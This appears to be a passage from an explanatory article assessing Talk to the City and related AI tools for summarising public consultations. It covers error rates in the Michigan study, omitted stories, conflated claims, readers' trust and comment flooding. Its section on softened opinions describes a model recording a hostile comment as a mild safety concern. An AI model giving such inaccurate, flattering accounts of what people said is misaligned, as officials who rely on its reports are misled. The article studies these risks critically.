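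Use by national parties is harder to assess. In a talk on SayIt, Tang said that Japan's ruling party and its two largest opposition parties were all using broad listening. Tang didn't name their software, and described a process in which people respond to each other's ideas, which a report from Talk to the City or Kouchou AI doesn't let them do by itself. The remark is therefore weak evidence that the parties had adopted either tool.

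Anno's own party, Team Mirai, is better documented. Anno won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament in July 2025, and by the end of that year the party was putting much of its effort into conversations with an AI interviewer. The interviewer asks people to explain their opinions, then tests those opinions with follow-up questions. Schneier and Sanders counted more than 8,200 sessions. For a consultation on shrinking parliament, AI condensed over 36,000 messages into thirteen findings with citations to individual users. This is close to what Turan and McKenzie had hoped to add to Talk to the City.

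A second chatbot, Idobata, turns a conversation into a proposed amendment to the party's manifesto. Version 1.0 of the manifesto attracted about 9,700 suggestions, nearly all through the bot, and the party accepted 348. Each accepted change is a decision that an outsider can trace, whereas most Talk to the City reports can't be linked to one.

Anno told Schneier and Sanders that users of such tools may be unrepresentative and that the AI may distort what they say. Anno therefore uses the tools to discover a range of views rather than to count votes. Tokyo's new category for young people suits this approach well, because a government can learn that it has missed a subject without knowing what share of residents care about it. After visiting Taiwan, Anno also concluded that people will tire of taking part unless they can see politicians act on what they contribute.

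### When people have little to say

In the Mina Foundation trial, the software had little input to summarise. Members of the blockchain project received governance proposals from its board through a bot on the chat service Discord, and could vote and explain their reasons. Fewer than half responded, and many of those voted without explaining why. Turan and McKenzie found that the resulting reports had fewer topics than others based on similar numbers of people, and far fewer claims under each topic. The foundation kept its discussions confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reports affected a decision.

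Turan and McKenzie blame weak incentives. Mina members who had already voted had little reason to write an essay as well. By contrast, people at the Taiwanese workshops were already talking to each other, and the former prisoners whom the institute's partner interviewed in Michigan knew the report might help change policies that affected them.

They hoped their planned interviewing chatbot would help. Team Mirai's interviewer is some evidence that this could work, since one user spent forty minutes explaining why parliament should shrink. But that user had chosen to open a political party's app, and Schneier and Sanders note that most of the interviewer's conversations are short.

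## How accurate are its reports, and what do they leave out?

In the most detailed published check of Talk to the City, 12 people in Michigan reviewed the claims GPT-4 had drawn from their own interviews. They objected to about one claim in twenty, which is a good result for the model. But they judged only the claims in the report, so the check didn't measure what the model had left out.

### The Michigan study

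The institute ran the study with Silent Cry, a non-profit that serves former prisoners and their families. Ten of the 12 interviewees had been in prison, many of them for more than ten years. Nishio's *Using AI to Give People a Voice* summarises the institute's account of the method. The team interviewed participants by video between 8 July and 7 August 2023 and asked what problems the community faced and what policies might help. It transcribed about eight hours of video, cut filler words and the interviewer's remarks, and gave the text to GPT-4 Turbo. Participants had agreed to this and knew the transcripts would go to OpenAI's servers.

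The model produced 529 claims, between 30 and 79 per person. Each participant then flagged any that seemed wrong, and the team reviewed the flags. Turan and McKenzie report these results:

| Participants' objection | Claims | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate, or unwanted for another reason | 15 | Removed them |
| Inaccurate | 7 | Corrected them |
| Filed under the wrong topic | 4 | Corrected them |

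There were 26 objections to the 529 claims, a rate of 4.91%. Of the disputed claims, 11 were corrected and 15 were removed. Turan and McKenzie count only the removals in their "revised error rate" of 2.84%. The name is misleading because the removed claims were not in the final report, which had 514 claims. Participants had approved the corrected ones.

The 4.91% includes claims that people objected to for reasons other than accuracy, and only seven claims, or 1.3%, misreported what somebody had said. Individual rates ran from 0 to 13.51%. The person with the highest rate asked for 5 of 37 claims to be removed but didn't call any of them inaccurate.

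Six of the twelve participants flagged no claims. The other six objected to 26 of their 304 claims, or 8.6%. Perhaps the model happened to do well on half the interviews, or some participants skimmed a list of thirty or fifty claims and approved it. The team could have tested this by adding a few false claims and counting how many the participants caught.

Turan and McKenzie found no invented claims, which is reassuring because invention would be the worst fault in a record of what people said. But the study was small, the tool's developers ran it, and it used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now an old model. Current models would probably misread fewer sentences, though many consultations supply messier material than edited interviews. A report creator who skips the participants' review will publish the faulty claims with the rest. The figures don't apply to scatter.

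A claim can also be correct in substance but use words the speaker would avoid. The AI Objectives Institute lists this among the problems it found in Michigan, where the model used the word "convict".

### What the report left out

Turan and McKenzie conclude that language models find broad themes more reliably than telling details. Their example of an omission is the story of an interviewee who left prison and couldn't find a home despite doing everything right. She moved into an abandoned house because she felt safer there than on the streets, and repaired it over several years until the owner signed it over to her. Her story didn't appear among the quotes on housing in any version of the report. Turan and McKenzie explain that a claim such as "there needs to be better access to housing" loses the human side of an experience like hers.

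She could have approved every claim attributed to her even if the story didn't appear anywhere. Researchers who test search engines measure both precision, the share of results that are correct, and recall, the share of relevant material that the search finds. The Michigan study measured something like precision. If a person makes fifty points in an interview and the model extracts thirty of them correctly, the error rate for that interview is zero, even though twenty points are missing.

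To measure recall, someone has to list the points in the material without relying on the model's report. Turan and McKenzie suggest a similar check, in which participants do their own quick analysis to compare with the model's, but they don't report trying it.

Colby, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on PolicyPulse, a different system that uses GPT-4 to find themes in Reddit posts for policy researchers. Two of the team listed the themes in two expert reports, one on climate change and one on children's screen use, then looked for each theme in PolicyPulse's output. They found 11 of 15 climate themes (73%) and 16 of 19 screen-use themes (84%).

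These figures show what a recall test looks like, but they are hard to interpret because the climate report came from the World Meteorological Organization, and Reddit users may not have discussed some of its subjects. A fairer test of Talk to the City would compare its report with a list that human analysts made from the same comments.

Omissions matter more if they mainly affect people with unusual views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests 18 language models for this, but not Talk to the City. The researchers asked 1,000 Americans for their views on tariffs and another 1,000 how AI was changing their lives. They also asked each person whether their opinion differed from most people's, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the models' summaries covered it. Scores for people who thought they were in a minority were up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower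 on AI.

The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, including one from somebody who uses AI to help ferment kombucha. Most models covered these less well too, and the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. These gaps are modest but probably not due to chance, because randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

A specially trained model gave these scores, and its judgments correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48). General-purpose language models did worse, all correlating below 0.4, so an organisation shouldn't rely on a chatbot alone to check whether its report is fair.

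Talk to the City might handle unusual opinions better than the models in that study, which wrote one summary of everything they received. The tool at least processes a lone opinion separately when it extracts claims, though the opinion may not fit any of the headings.

Any summary leaves something out. Beth Simone Noveck, who helps train public servants to consult the public, argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026) that "every act of compression determines what becomes visible" and what disappears. She wants AI summaries to preserve disagreement, to let readers trace them to the evidence, and to be open to challenge by the people they represent.

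A careful summary can omit most of its source material. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used an AI system other than Talk to the City to turn 2,480 residents' accounts of schools in a North Carolina district into 124 first-person stories. The system selected three to five quotes for each story, so at least three-quarters of the accounts can't have been used. Both AI systems and human analysts have to leave things out, because nobody would read a summary as long as the original.

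Report creators can't include everything, but they can check which opinions were left out and give people a way to restore them. The Michigan participants could mark a claim as inaccurate, misfiled or unwanted. A fourth option, "something important is missing", would have taken little effort to add and might have recovered the story of the house.

### Claims that overlap or run together

In its process card, the institute estimates that up to 10% of the opinions extracted in reports so far repeated another opinion or were under the wrong topic, compared with at most 19 claims (3.6%) in the Michigan study. The card doesn't explain how the institute arrived at 10%, but the comparison suggests that Michigan was a favourable case. Repetition can also push a topic up the report, because each duplicate the model misses counts as another claim.

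The report on Taiwan's AI Assembly workshops had the opposite problem as well. Under "Future Prospects and Challenges", it listed "Workshop and Discussion" and "Workshop Experience" as separate subtopics. Turan and McKenzie explain that the first was about the workshops' possible effects and the second about what it was like to attend, but few readers would guess that from the titles.

One version of the report merged two participants' questions about hospitals. One had asked whether smart wheelchairs would reduce the number of times patients came to hospital, and the other had asked whether technology would reduce the number of people accompanying patients. The model summarised both as a claim that technology may reduce how often caregivers visit the hospital, which confuses patients' visits with their companions' visits and turns two questions into a prediction. The difference matters to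 a hospital because fewer patient visits would free up staff, while fewer companions might leave patients without help.

Fewer headings would reduce the overlap but make errors like this one more likely. Turan and McKenzie don't count the conflated claims, so the hospital example shows that the error happens but not how often.

Quotations are the tool's main protection against such errors, since anyone who opened the hospital claim could see that it didn't match what was quoted, but most readers may never look. Overney and colleagues made their stories available to residents for four months and recorded 2,183 sessions. Only 12% of users interacted with the citations, though many of the 21 people in the user studies said they valued having them. Talk to the City has a different interface, so more of its readers could check the quotations, but a report creator would be unwise to rely on them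 to find the mistakes.

Overney's team reviewed every story before release. To sort accounts into themes, it ran the model three times and kept only the assignments that appeared in all three runs. This reduces misfiling but may lose accounts that are hard to classify.

A summary can mention every argument and still attach one to the wrong proposal, so a test for conflation has to check how ideas connect. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) proposes a method and tries it on debates in the European Parliament. The method matches the proposals in a debate with those in the summary, then compares the arguments connected to them. It would also suit Talk to the City, which may separate a reason from the opinion it supports.

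In May 2024 the institute was carrying out its own comparison of the tool's reports with the output of older techniques such as topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It doesn't appear to have published the results. They would help potential users decide whether the language model is worth using, although a report could be better than an older method's output and still be incomplete.

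### What readers' approval is worth

After the AI Assembly, people from the institute and Taiwan's digital ministry interviewed "several users" who knew other online deliberation tools. The interviewees agreed that the report explained the context and nuances of the issues better than those tools did. One compared Polis to a traditional poll and thought Talk to the City gave more philosophical depth. Others expected it to be less biased than an opinionated human summariser, and thought people who had missed the workshops could follow the report.

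These comments are useful to a designer but are weak evidence of accuracy. Turan and McKenzie don't give the number of interviewees or the questions, and the interviewers had a stake in the answers. Nobody tested what the readers had understood. Someone who missed a workshop would also find it hard to notice what the report omits.

Researchers have since measured reactions to other systems more carefully. Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues tested VoicesView, which summarises comments from council meetings and links each statement to its source (*Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, 2026). After using it, 46% of the 72 participants felt that local government heard them, up from 28% before. However, they had only read other people's comments, and their own influence over the council had not changed.

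Two other results from that study are more informative. The proportion of participants who correctly answered a factual question about how council meetings work rose from 53% to 74%. Yan and colleagues also tested the search step separately, and found that its precision rose from 49.0% to 84.4% when a model first wrote an imaginary comment on the user's subject and the search then looked for real comments that resembled it. Testing accuracy separately from readers' reactions, as they did, makes it much harder to assume that a report is accurate because readers like it.

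The distinction matters because this kind of presentation can be persuasive. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 181 people saw decisions that went against their preferences. An interactive display of other people's experiences increased their trust and made the decisions seem more legitimate. That is welcome if the display is faithful, but a government could presumably get some of the same benefit from a misleading one.

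Readers don't automatically trust AI summaries. Colby and colleagues asked 11 policy researchers to compare PolicyPulse with their usual methods, allowing 10 to 15 minutes for each. The participants found about two more themes on average with the tool, but they gave data quality the fewest positive ratings of anything in the survey. They wanted to know who the Reddit users were and to see the original posts. People also seem to judge an AI summary partly by what they would have without it. Overney and colleagues found that people in a controlled experiment had notable criticisms of using AI to write the stories, whereas residents of the school district broadly accepted it because there was so much feedback to get through.

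### Softened opinions

Turan and McKenzie call the model "relatively objective" but warn in the same paper that it may misrepresent opinions that many people find offensive. AI companies train models on human ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), partly to make the output less offensive. But a consultation tool needs to report opinions faithfully "even when those opinions are politically incorrect or widely considered immoral".

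A model with no stake in an issue has no motive to favour one side, but its training may still bias its summaries. Suppose a resident writes that a hostel for migrants should close because migrants are criminals, and the model records the claim as "some residents are concerned about safety near the hostel". An official might respond by improving the street lighting, without knowing that the problem was hostility towards the migrants.

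A human analyst might soften the comment too, but analysts differ, while every organisation that uses the same model may get the same skew. Turan and McKenzie say this skew is possible but don't measure it. A report creator could check for it roughly by adding some harshly worded test comments to a trial run and seeing how the report summarises them, or by comparing models from different companies.

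### Who sends the comments

Even an accurate summary can mislead if the comments came from the wrong people or were machine-generated. The tool leaves sampling and identity checks to the report creator. A union with a membership list can manage both reasonably well, but a city with an open web form can't easily tell whether a hundred comments came from a hundred residents, one campaigner or a language model.

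The language-model version of the tool should merge copied messages into one claim, which limits their effect on the order of topics, although the claim may appear to have thousands of supporters. In scatter, the other version, the copies would form a large, dense group on the map. AI-written comments are harder to deal with in either version, because a campaigner can have an AI write a thousand different arguments for the same position. The language-model version could then extract hundreds of distinct claims and move the campaigner's subject to the top of the report.

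Kouchou AI's developers planned a defence against such flooding, but their announcement, which Nishio reproduces, lists it only as a "defense function against majority attack" and doesn't explain how it would work. It isn't clear whether the developers have built it. The software can extract dense clusters, which could help staff notice copied text, but many sincere people making the same complaint would also form a dense cluster.

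In *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024) mention Talk to the City among the tools that already summarise online consultations, and discuss several ways to protect such consultations. They suggest giving the public access to every statement, including those that moderators removed. They also suggest letting participants appeal to a body independent of the organisers, which could check AI-written text before publication. They consider "proof of humanity", meaning ways to show that a real person is behind an account, and acknowledge the tension with privacy.

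Open access is probably the most useful of these for a city, since journalists and campaigners could look for copied text or rerun the analysis. It suits a workplace survey less well, because a manager might recognise an employee from the details of a complaint. A union could instead send each member a link that works once and keep names out of the data. That would stop outsiders from flooding the survey, but the members who answered might still differ from those who didn't.
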